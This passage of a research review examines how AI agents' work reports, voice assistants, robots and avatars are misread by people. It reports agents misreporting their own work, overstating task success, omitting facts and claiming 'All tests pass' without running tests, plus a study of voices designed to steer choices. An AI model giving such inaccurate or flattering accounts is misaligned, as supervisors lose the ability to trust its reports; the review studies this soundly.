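Their second measure, *recoverability*, is how well a reader can reconstruct the log from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command. The researchers gave the list an F1 score, which combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions that appear in the list. The average was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. This figure also mostly reflects brevity. If a report made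 four claims about a session with 59 actions, and the reader listed one correct action for each claim, the score would be 0.13.

The reports were nearly as incomplete when the work went well as when it went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a report's length whether the work went well.

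Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They converted the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of action types and calculated

Drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then reads and edits it again, but never runs the tests. Its report mentions an edit and a test run. Both steps appear in the plan, which gives 2/2, but only the edit appears in the log, which gives 1/2. The drift is 0.5, so the report matches the plan more closely than the log.

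In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions. Drift rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that agents that abandon their plans tend to write reports that lean back towards those plans.

The drift may be real, but the correlation overstates the evidence for it, because part of the correlation follows from the formula. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the drift can be positive only when the agent has departed from the plan. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three sequences didn't explain the correlation, but this doesn't remove the constraint. The measure is also coarse, with only about four claims per report.

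### False and unsupported claims

Omission measures don't show whether the claims in a report are right. Yang and colleagues checked the claims in a random sample of 435 work reports, also from SWE-chat. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. Some of these claims may have been true by luck, and calling a claim unfaithful doesn't imply that it was a lie.

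To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues collected 339 other claims that the agent had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these claims into four slightly overlapping categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100. |
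| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. There were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explained that a tool doesn't print its completion message in a trial run. The user had output from a trial run that contained the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check applied to an older version. |

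In most of these examples, the agent had done real work but drew a false conclusion from it. In another session, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. The plug-in still hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported that the test passed with a stand-in and that nobody had yet checked the real program. One or two sentences would have been enough to replace the false assurance with this information.

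Agents sometimes report work they never did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an agent that reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Sorting out the admitted errors took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, but the median case took three messages and under six minutes. The recorded activity excludes time the agent spent waiting for the user, so it doesn't measure how much of the user's time the error took up. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the user's first challenge in each case, the share was 31%. The comparison messages didn't come from sessions with similar software faults, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about the software rather than the report.

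The challenged claims also over-represent errors that users can notice. A user who refreshes a page will soon see that the results are still missing, but few users would discover that a health check was for the wrong version.

### What users say about it

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for users' accounts of agents handling a delegated task in ways the user did not expect. A language model identified 6,623 such accounts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories, a taxonomy they call MANDATE.

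In 679 descriptions (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. This was the fourth most common category, after continuing without making progress, ignoring an instruction and departing from the expected work. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. None of the 23 categories covers reports that leave something out, possibly because users can't complain about omissions they never discover.

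The counts do not show how often each failure happens, because people choose what to post about. Mittal and colleagues therefore also asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate failures described in short scenarios. Participants generally expected the categories they considered more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They rated misreported actions, among others, as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are partly guesses, since many participants had not experienced the failures they rated. Those who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than other participants did.

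When asked what they would do about misreporting, participants often proposed checking the agent's output themselves. One participant routinely reviewed every change before committing it "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This is sensible, but it takes up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

### Can software check the claims?

A program that compares each claim with the execution log could do some of this checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich built one for their study. It used simple rules to match claims to actions where possible, and a language model to judge the rest. The model's verdicts suggested that 35.3% of claims had no support in the log.

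A person then judged 99 of the claims by hand without first seeing the model's verdicts. The person found support for 36 of them, and the model had found support for 66. The two agreed 56% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. Their omission measure relies on some of the same model's matches, but a model that finds support too readily produces too many matches, so true omission would be higher than measured, if anything.

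Few studies test their measurements this way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on agents that do scientific research, notes that the evidence against agents' reports comes almost entirely from expert review or a single model acting as judge. When researchers have validated these judgments at all, they have done so for whole submissions, not individual claims.

Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and their four categories of error. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were right. Without the categories, and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. In one report, this simpler version missed an unfaithful claim that FaithDetector caught: the agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll",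 but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

FaithDetector's results can't be compared directly with the failed checker's, because that checker used its model only for claims that simple rules couldn't classify. FaithDetector's score also depends on the researchers' annotations, which may contain some of the detector's errors. Still, the results suggest that a strong model with access to the full record can catch most false claims before a supervisor relies on them.

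A claim checker can't flag a fact that the report leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that developers who reward agents only for avoiding false claims will encourage omission, because an agent could do well by reporting almost nothing. By that standard, Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest of the twelve file reviewers, since it falsely claimed completeness in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews. But in three quarters of those reviews, the user would not have learned that the agent had missed any files.

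## What gets lost between a voice assistant and its listener?

Users can reread a written report or compare it with the log, but speech is gone once the device has played it. Speech also has *prosody*, the tone, pace, loudness and pauses that influence how people understand the words. A voice assistant may miss a user's prosody, and its own may suggest things that don't correspond to anything in the system.

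### How voice assistants are built

Suppose someone phones a clinic, and its voice assistant offers a Thursday afternoon appointment. The caller would prefer a morning, hesitates, and says, "That could work..."

OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, compares three designs for a voice assistant. In one, the *chained* design, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In another, the *speech-to-speech* design, a single model takes in and produces audio.

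| Step | Chained design | Speech-to-speech design | What the caller hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The caller answers | The recogniser receives the audio and passes on the words "That could work" | The model receives the audio, including the hesitation | Their own voice and the room around them |
| The system chooses a reply | The language model has only text | The model has the audio | A short silence |
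| The system speaks | The synthesiser has the reply's text and some voice settings | The same model produces the audio | A voice with a particular tone, pace and accent |

The chained design creates an access difference at the first step, because the hesitation never reaches the language model. Developers may still prefer this design because they can inspect the text at each stage and check a reply before the caller hears it.

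A speech-to-speech model has more information about tone, as OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* notes, but the user can't easily check how the model interpreted their speech. Any transcript an app displays of the user's words comes from a separate recogniser, and OpenAI warns that it may differ from the model's interpretation. A user could therefore see their request transcribed correctly on screen while the model acts on a different one.

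In GPT-Live, the remaining design in OpenAI's guide, one model handles the conversation while a separate backend reasons and uses tools. Developers who run their own backend build its requests from transcripts, so the caller's hesitation can still disappear when the first model hands over the task.

### A command nobody gave

In early 2018, owners of Amazon's Echo speakers reported that Alexa, the built-in assistant, was laughing for no apparent reason. One owner quoted by Fortune (2018) wrote that nobody had been in the room. Another found no sign in the app that the device had detected a command. Others heard the laugh after asking for something else. A user quoted by NPR (2018) was trying to turn off some lights, which kept turning back on. After the third request, Alexa "did an evil laugh".

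Amazon said its Alexa speakers were laughing at random because they could, in rare circumstances, mistakenly detect the phrase "Alexa, laugh". The company disabled that phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?" It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers* (2018), Amazon released the update on the day it confirmed the problem.

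The longer command makes false detections less likely. The spoken reply lets people know which command the device has acted on, though it can't prevent false detections. Someone who asks about the lights and hears "Sure, I can laugh" can tell that the device misheard them, which they couldn't tell from a laugh alone.

Amazon's account of why Alexa laughed may not cover every case. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) noted that the company didn't explain why the speakers misheard the phrase, or why some laughed when nobody was speaking.

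### When the user's tone makes no difference

An assistant can also get every word right and miss how the user said them. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that take in audio directly. They used a speech synthesiser to record 353 tasks, such as maths problems, in four versions each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. Each model did the task and, in a separate call, labelled the tone of voice as neutral or frustrated. Ten people also labelled short excerpts from some of the neutrally worded recordings.

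| Recording | Labelled "frustrated" by the models | Labelled "frustrated" by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral words, neutral voice | 0–2.5% | 25% |
| Neutral words, frustrated voice | 0–3.1% | 56% |
| Frustrated words, neutral voice | 40–75% | Not tested |

The models relied on the words even though they were instructed to ignore the content. Most of the models could still detect strong emotion from tone. When actors spoke neutral sentences in a very angry voice, seven of the eight models labelled at least 73% of the recordings as frustrated. The frustration in the synthetic speech was much milder, and people classified only 65.3% of the excerpts correctly.

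Some information about the voice reached the two open-weight models. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish the frustrated voices from the neutral ones. In the part of each model that first processes audio, the classifiers were right 67% and 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At the point where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61% and 54%, and the 54% is no better than chance. The proprietary models don't allow this kind of test, so the evidence that they "hear" frustration, as the paper's title claims, is weaker.

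The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on the accuracy of seven models, and the eighth was somewhat more accurate. Stable accuracy is welcome, since the answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the user's mood. But Luo and colleagues argue that it doesn't show a model copes well with frustrated users if the model never registers their frustration. A later model that does might behave differently.

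For some requests, the user's tone should change what the assistant does. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 such scenarios, in which an assistant helps a simulated user choose among 11 options. The user has three needs that the opening request doesn't mention. Someone asking for a cheap flight might also require it to be nonstop and prefer a short, daytime journey. If the assistant suggests a night flight, the user in one version says, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other version, the user hesitantly says only "That could work...", and the assistant has to ask what is wrong.

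The table shows how often two audio models from the Qwen family ended with the best option.

| What the assistant received | Reservation shown only by tone | Reservation stated in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the audio | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Transcript and the correct judgment | 40.5% | 50.0% |

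Adding the audio made almost no difference, but putting the tone into words helped much more. When the need went unstated, written emotion labels raised the average success rate to 32.5% with one speech-emotion recogniser and 29.0% with another. The rate reached 39.6% when the model first had to judge from the audio whether the user was satisfied and write down its answer before deciding what to do. In a separate test, one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, judged satisfaction correctly for 85% of the clips, compared with 92% for people. Like the role-playing models that could state what their characters had heard, it could identify the user's reaction when asked but made little use of it otherwise.

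Some of the improvement may not come from the user's tone. In a smaller test with five text models, the success rate was 34.8% with no information about the user's reaction and 68.1% with correct information. But it rose to 53.3% when a label always marked the user as unsatisfied, whether or not this was true. Much of the benefit may come from discouraging the assistant from settling too early. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a version in which the model made its written judgment from the transcript alone. Both audio models are also small and old by current standards, so newer ones may use tone better.

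### What the caller can't tell from the voice

In the other direction, the caller hears a voice but can't see what the system is doing. GPT-Live's voice may say "I'm checking that" before any check has begun, and OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that such a promise "does not confirm that backend work has started". Interrupting the voice also doesn't stop the backend. A caller who says "wait" and hears the assistant fall silent may wrongly assume that a booking in progress has stopped too.

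The system can also be wrong about what the caller has heard because its record of the conversation is inaccurate, even if its reasoning is sound. Software often generates speech faster than it plays it, so when a caller interrupts, the model's context may include sentences that were never played. Microsoft describes a command that deletes the unplayed part, so that the context doesn't contain text "that the user doesn't know about". This hasn't always worked. In 2024 a developer complained in a forum post, *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, that OpenAI's system often kept five to ten seconds of speech the user hadn't heard, which could make the next reply seem disjointed.

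OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers to track the transcript, the audio played and the backend's progress separately. It also recommends testing a booking assistant by listening to its confirmation and then checking which appointment the system saved.

Listening sounds are a subtler problem. In Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, an "uh huh" from the listener is evidence of understanding. GPT-Live can make such sounds while the user is still talking, and developers can set how often, from never to "very frequent". One sample prompt, for an encouraging coach, asks for roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. The model processes what the user says, so the sounds may come at fitting moments. But if only the setting differs, a caller who hears twelve sounds has no more reason to feel understood than one who hears three. Another sample prompt, for a maths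 tutor, asks for sounds that don't indicate whether the answer is correct, presumably because a pupil could take a warm "mm-hm" to mean "yes".

### How certain a voice sounds

Listeners judge a speaker's certainty partly from prosody. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) summarises research in which people sounded more confident when they spoke faster, louder and at a lower pitch, with fewer and shorter pauses. The same features had the same effects in synthetic speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes an experiment in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without any "um" or "uh" and least confident with one in the middle of a sentence.

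These impressions are often wrong even when the speaker is a person. For *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) recorded 20 people completing 30 sentences each, some about public transport in Boston and others requiring a choice between words such as "pugnacious", "craven" and "spoffish". Speakers had to choose quickly, read the whole sentence aloud and rate their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners who hadn't seen the questions or the alternatives then rated how certain each speaker sounded.

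Speakers rated their certainty at 2.6 on average, and listeners rated it at 3.5. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.42. Listeners overestimated speakers' certainty by more than one point in 41% of the 600 recordings and underestimated it by more than one point in only 8%.

Pon-Barry and Shieber call a speaker *transparent* if they sound certain when they feel certain and uncertain when they feel uncertain. When ratings of 3 or more were counted as certain, speakers were transparent in 64% of the recordings. Some talked like radio broadcasters and sounded sure of everything, while others sounded doubtful even when they felt sure. Transparency doesn't depend on being right, so someone who feels and sounds certain but gives the wrong answer is still transparent.

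The idea carries over to a voice assistant if model confidence replaces the speaker's feeling. A transparent assistant would sound sure when the model assigned its answer a high probability and hesitant when it assigned a low one. In a basic chained design, prosody alone can't convey this difference because the synthesiser receives text and voice settings but not the model's probabilities. It reads a guess and a well-supported answer the same way unless the wording differs. A speech-to-speech model could in principle vary its delivery, but developers can also fix the delivery in advance. One of OpenAI's sample prompts, for a fast-talking radio announcer, includes the instruction "Sound confident and lively."

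### Sarcasm that nobody intended

Prosody can also change what listeners think the words mean. If "Great choice" sounds sarcastic, the user may take it as criticism. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026) tested which features of a synthetic voice have this effect. The researchers took 24 sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic and generated each in eight versions, combining fast or slow speech, loud or soft volume, and lively or flat pitch. Sixty-six people and Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts audio, rated how sarcastic the recordings sounded on a five-point scale, without any context.

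| Change in the voice | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on the model's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loud instead of soft | +0.29 | +0.04 |
| Slow instead of fast | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Flat pitch instead of lively | +0.14 | +0.13 |

Only loudness had a statistically reliable effect on people's ratings, and only speed had one on the model's. The two sets of ratings were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.11. A developer who used this model to screen an assistant's speech for accidental sarcasm would tend to flag slow sentences and miss loud ones.

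The effects are small, about a third of a point, and come from one synthetic voice and one model. Many of the listeners weren't native English speakers. Listeners also agreed poorly with one another, so even a model that matched the average perfectly would often be wrong about a particular user. In a real conversation, context would settle many of these cases.

### Do people trust a confident or friendly voice?

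People readily treat a voice as evidence about the speaker. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) cites research in which users attributed personality and emotions to machines based on vocal cues, even when the machine had no body. But in most studies, researchers ask people what they think of a voice, which doesn't show whether they would act on what it says.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, also measured choices. They designed synthetic voices to steer 36 participants towards particular products or false answers. An authoritative voice raised the selection rate from 22.7% to 77.3% in the question-answering task and from 2.9% to 61.7% in the shopping task. Participants often didn't notice the manipulation. Friendly and emotional voices tended to work best at moderate intensity, and an exaggerated tone of urgency could provoke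 resistance.

These are very large effects from a small sample, and all the voices were female and spoke Mandarin. A voice designed to mislead may also have more influence than an ordinary assistant's. Other evidence suggests that a voice's influence can disappear. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) reports that listeners rate lower-pitched voices as more competent and trustworthy, but it also describes an economic game in which changing the voice had no significant effect on how people invested, perhaps because the players could see how their partner behaved and this mattered more than how the partner sounded.

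If that is right, a confident voice influences listeners most when they have no other way to judge the answer, as is common for blind people who ask a device what is in front of them. According to research cited in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition tool were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. They might check an answer by using another sense, trying a second device or asking a sighted person, but by then the spoken answer is gone.

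Trust can do harm whatever its source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. The experiment doesn't show that a warm or confident voice creates this trust. The evidence that people take warmth as a sign of understanding is weaker still, because a listener can find a voice friendly, or even choose what it recommends, without believing that the system has understood them.

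## How do people misread what a robot can see and what an avatar expresses?

People draw conclusions from how a robot or an animated character looks, and these can be wrong. A robot's eyes suggest that it can see its surroundings, but the camera behind them may cover only a small part of the room. An animated character's frown suggests that something has displeased it, but the frown may be a by-product of the animation software.

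### A human head with a narrow camera

A person's field of view, the area they can see without turning their head, is more than 180° wide. Robot cameras typically cover less than 60°, and Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, covers 54.4°. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which this difference caused trouble. A robot was tidying the middle of a table while a person watched a video at the right-hand end. The person asked, "Can you pass the cup?", meaning a cup at the left-hand end.

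The robot had not turned its head, so the cup wasn't in its record of the scene. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over. The robot could have looked around, but if it had looked to the right first, the person might have wondered why it was turning away from the cup.

The cup is outside the camera's view, which is an access difference. The person makes a perspective error by believing that the robot can see the cup. Without that error, the person could easily make up for the access difference by saying which end of the table the cup is on.

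Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that people have serious difficulty judging what a social robot knows from its sensors. People need to judge this to understand the robot's behaviour, but most of them don't know how the sensors work. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023) warns that people may assume a robot sees everything around it, and so rely on it to spot hazards or notice its own mistakes. The occupants of a semi-autonomous car made the same kind of error when they assumed it had detected a stopped fire engine.

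### Showing people what the robot can see

Wang and colleagues tested four ways of marking the limits of Pepper's view. Their 41 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the real scene, and assembled a toy aeroplane using screws and screwdrivers from a table in front of the robot. For each of four objects, they guessed whether Pepper could see it. If they thought it could, they asked the robot to hand the object over. Otherwise, they said they would take it themselves. The experimenters never told them whether they were right.

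Everyone made one guess without any indicator and one with each of the two indicators at the robot's head. For the last guess, 21 people had Extended Blocks and 20 had Blocks at Task.

| Indicator | What participants saw | Correct guesses | Average time | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Pepper's ordinary head | 66% | 9.6 seconds | 5.7 |
| Eye Sockets | Eyes set deeper in the head | 85% | 11.0 seconds | 5.6 |
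| Near-Eye Blocks | Small blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 seconds | 5.3 |
| Extended Blocks | Panels running from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 seconds | 6.2 |
| Blocks at Task | Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% | 11.4 seconds | 5.9 |

The 66% accuracy without an indicator is only slightly better than the roughly 63% that someone would have achieved by always assuming that Pepper could see the object, since two of the four objects were always in view and a third was in view half the time.

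Confidence was high in every condition, and the data favoured the indicators having no effect on it. People who guessed wrong without an indicator rated their confidence at 5.57 on average, barely below the overall average of 5.73. The four who guessed wrong with Extended Blocks averaged 6.5. Like the readers of language models' explanations, these participants had little sense of when they were wrong.

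Participants who guessed wrong with Extended Blocks had misinterpreted the panels. The panels were meant to block off what the robot couldn't see, but the headset can't display anything fully opaque, so the objects behind them stayed visible. Some participants took the panels for beams of vision coming out of the robot's eyes. One concluded that "the robot could see it because the flare illuminated the red screwdriver". These participants correctly identified the boundary of the robot's view but confused which side of it the robot could see.

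Blocks at Task avoided this mistake, but some participants needed time to work out how the blocks on the table related to the robot's eyes. They took about five seconds longer than people with Extended Blocks, the only time difference with strong evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend blocks on the table where accuracy is critical. Where augmented reality isn't available, they suggest building robots with deeper eye sockets. In the test, they set the virtual eyeball back until lines from its centre past the edges of the socket formed an angle of 54.4°, the width of the camera's view.

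The ranking of the indicators is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The 95% was 19 people out of 20 and the 81% was 17 out of 21, and both groups had already practised with other displays. All participants were aged 18 to 30 and came from one university. Pepper also kept its head still, whereas a robot that moves around would see more and give people more clues about where it is looking.

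The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem is due to the human-like head, because every robot in it had one. Deeper eye sockets helped, which suggests that people judge a robot's vision partly from its eyes. But the small blocks also changed the head and hardly helped.

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that designing robots to imitate people can make their abilities harder to anticipate. In their online study, explaining the technical concepts behind a robot gave people a better idea of its abilities. A robot could also correct the user as it works by saying what it perceives. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) proposes testing this, as well as less human-sounding explanations when people are likely to overestimate a robot.

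### Movement that shows where a robot is heading

An agent that writes a work report usually has no estimate of what the reader will conclude from it. Some robots do estimate what an observer will conclude, but only about which object they are about to pick up. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced the idea, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) developed it into a method for planning movements.

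A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement so far.

The method assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and costlier paths are less probable:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, then gives the observer's estimate of the goal:

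P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(now)) / exp(−V(start))

Here P(goal) is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved, V(now) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the hand's current position, and V(start) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the starting point. A goal seems probable if the hand has made little or no detour on the way to it.

In this example, two cups stand 20 centimetres apart. The robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back, midway between them, and will pick up the right-hand cup. Every 5 centimetres of movement costs one unit, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely targets. The hand can go straight to the cup or swing out to the right on the way. The table shows the situation when the hand is 20 centimetres forward.

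| Path | Distance left to the right-hand cup | Distance left to the left-hand cup | Probability of the right-hand cup | Total length of the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 20.6 cm | 25.0 cm | 0.71 | 41.2 cm |
| Swinging right | 20.6 cm | 32.0 cm | 0.91 | 45.6 cm |

Both cups are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. For the straight path, the probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup is 1 / (1 + exp(−(25.0 − 20.6)/5)) = 0.71. Swinging right is more legible because it takes the hand further from the left-hand cup and raises the probability to 0.91. It is also less predictable, because the path is 4.4 centimetres longer and an observer who already knows the goal would consider it only 0.42 times as probable as the straight path.

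To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the time the movement takes:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, which makes early clues count for more. Software that searches for the highest-scoring path produces the exaggerated swing without any rule about exaggeration.

### Do people read the movement as intended?

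Dragan and Srinivasa tested the method with 432 people recruited online, who saw videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored more points for earlier right answers and none for wrong ones. They averaged 6.75 points for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, a small but statistically reliable difference. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5.

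Other participants knew the goal and rated how well each video matched the movement they had imagined. The direct path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to push against that object to get a grip. The model's assumption that observers expect a direct reach was therefore also a mistake about their perspective, at least for this robot.

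In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility improved as the dot made larger detours, but only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement and guessed the goal. They guessed more accurately and confidently with a moderate detour than with the direct path or the largest detour. With the largest detour, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a movement may depart from what people expect.

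Other tests of legible movement have had mostly favourable results. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that it led to better performance, smoother collaboration, and more trust and comfort in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes a collaboration study in which legible movement led to more fluid teamwork than predictable movement. In *Legibot* (2024), people were better at predicting where a simulated restaurant robot was going when its route planning took legibility into account. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites research in which legible movement made people feel safer, but notes that researchers know little about how it affects the corrections people give a robot they supervise.

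Many of these scenes were simple. *Through the Clutter* (2024) points out that developers evaluated one recent system with a legibility score in an uncluttered scene with two evenly spaced objects. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises another recent method, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is.

Sometimes no movement can make a robot's goal clear. If three cups stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, swinging to either side would suggest an outer cup, so the direct path is the clearest. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when movement can't resolve an ambiguity.

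### How an emotion becomes an animated face

While a reaching hand only has to show which object it is heading for, an avatar's face has to convey an emotion that passes through several pieces of software. *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications* (Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind, built to help train professionals who interview children about suspected abuse. A trainee talks to a lifelike virtual child and has to judge from its reactions whether a question has calmed or upset it.

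Like some voice assistants, the system runs a chain of components, and ChatGPT writes the child's reply. The table shows what happens between that reply and the trainee's judgment.

| Step | What it passes on | How the emotion can get lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT writes the reply | Text | The words may only hint at the emotion |
| A synthesiser reads the text aloud | A voice | The tone may not fit the words, or the voice may not suit a child |
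| NVIDIA's Audio2Face analyses the voice | Settings for the facial muscles | The software may detect the wrong emotion or make the expression too faint |
| A second computer animates the face | A moving picture | The shape of the face may change how the expression looks, or the lips may lag behind the sound |
| The trainee looks and listens | A judgment | The trainee may see a different emotion |

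Audio2Face animates the face based on what it detects in the synthetic voice. It receives no label such as "angry" from ChatGPT, so a mistake in the voice carries over to the face. Its standard settings often produced expressions too subtle to recognise in a short clip, so Salehi and colleagues used an exaggerated setting for their experiment.

This design also limits the face while the child is listening. Audio2Face animates the face from the child's own voice, and nothing in the described system would make the face react to a question before the child starts to answer.

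### Anger that looks like sadness

Salehi and colleagues tested the faces with fixed scripts instead of live conversation. Two avatars, a girl called Amelia and a boy called Emory, each performed a joyful, a sad and an angry speech. Half of the 70 participants watched the clips with sound and half without. They rated how strongly each clip expressed each of five emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for the intended emotion.

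| Clip | With sound | Silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amelia, joy | 4.20 | 4.37 |
| Emory, joy | 3.77 | 2.91 |
| Amelia, anger | 3.11 | 2.17 |
| Emory, anger | 3.83 | 1.43 |

Sadness came across about equally well with and without sound (4.11 and 4.09 for Amelia, 3.63 and 3.34 for Emory). Without sound, viewers mostly missed the anger and often took it for sadness. Even with sound, they rated Amelia's angry speech higher for sadness (3.71) than for anger (3.11). Salehi and colleagues suggest that her soft features and higher voice made anger harder to convey, while Emory's angular face suited it.

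The researchers attribute the effect of sound mainly to tone of voice, but viewers who heard the clips also heard the words. The angry speech begins "It's not fair!", which would suggest anger even in a flat voice. A version with subtitles but no sound would have helped separate the effect of the words from that of the tone.

Both avatars spoke with a young woman's voice because the available children's voices sounded too young, and the two voices came from different synthesisers. Viewers tended to find the faces more realistic with the sound off, perhaps because they no longer noticed a mismatch between face and voice. A developer who chose the most realistic-looking version could therefore end up with the one that conveyed anger worst.

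### Does a more human face help?

*Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (Zhang, Faruk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more human-looking avatars are easier to read. Face-tracking software transferred expressions from short videos of people acting out six emotions to avatars of a human, a raccoon and a banana. Four people judged these avatars, and another 11 judged a larger set that also included a pig and a shark. A tool developed for rating robots rated the human avatar's human-likeness at 75 out of 100, the pig's at 66, the raccoon's at 48, the shark's at 37 and the banana's at 9.

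The raccoon avatar seemed to convey the intended emotions most reliably. In the first study, all four participants recognised surprise on the raccoon and the human, but on the banana some confused it with fear. In the second study, participants were more confident in their judgments of the raccoon than of the pig, the shark or the banana, but the difference between the raccoon and the human wasn't statistically reliable.

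The study had too few participants to establish which kind of avatar is best. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the first four judges agreed. It reports a kappa of 0.81 for the raccoon, where 1 is perfect agreement, but also states that every value was below 0.4.

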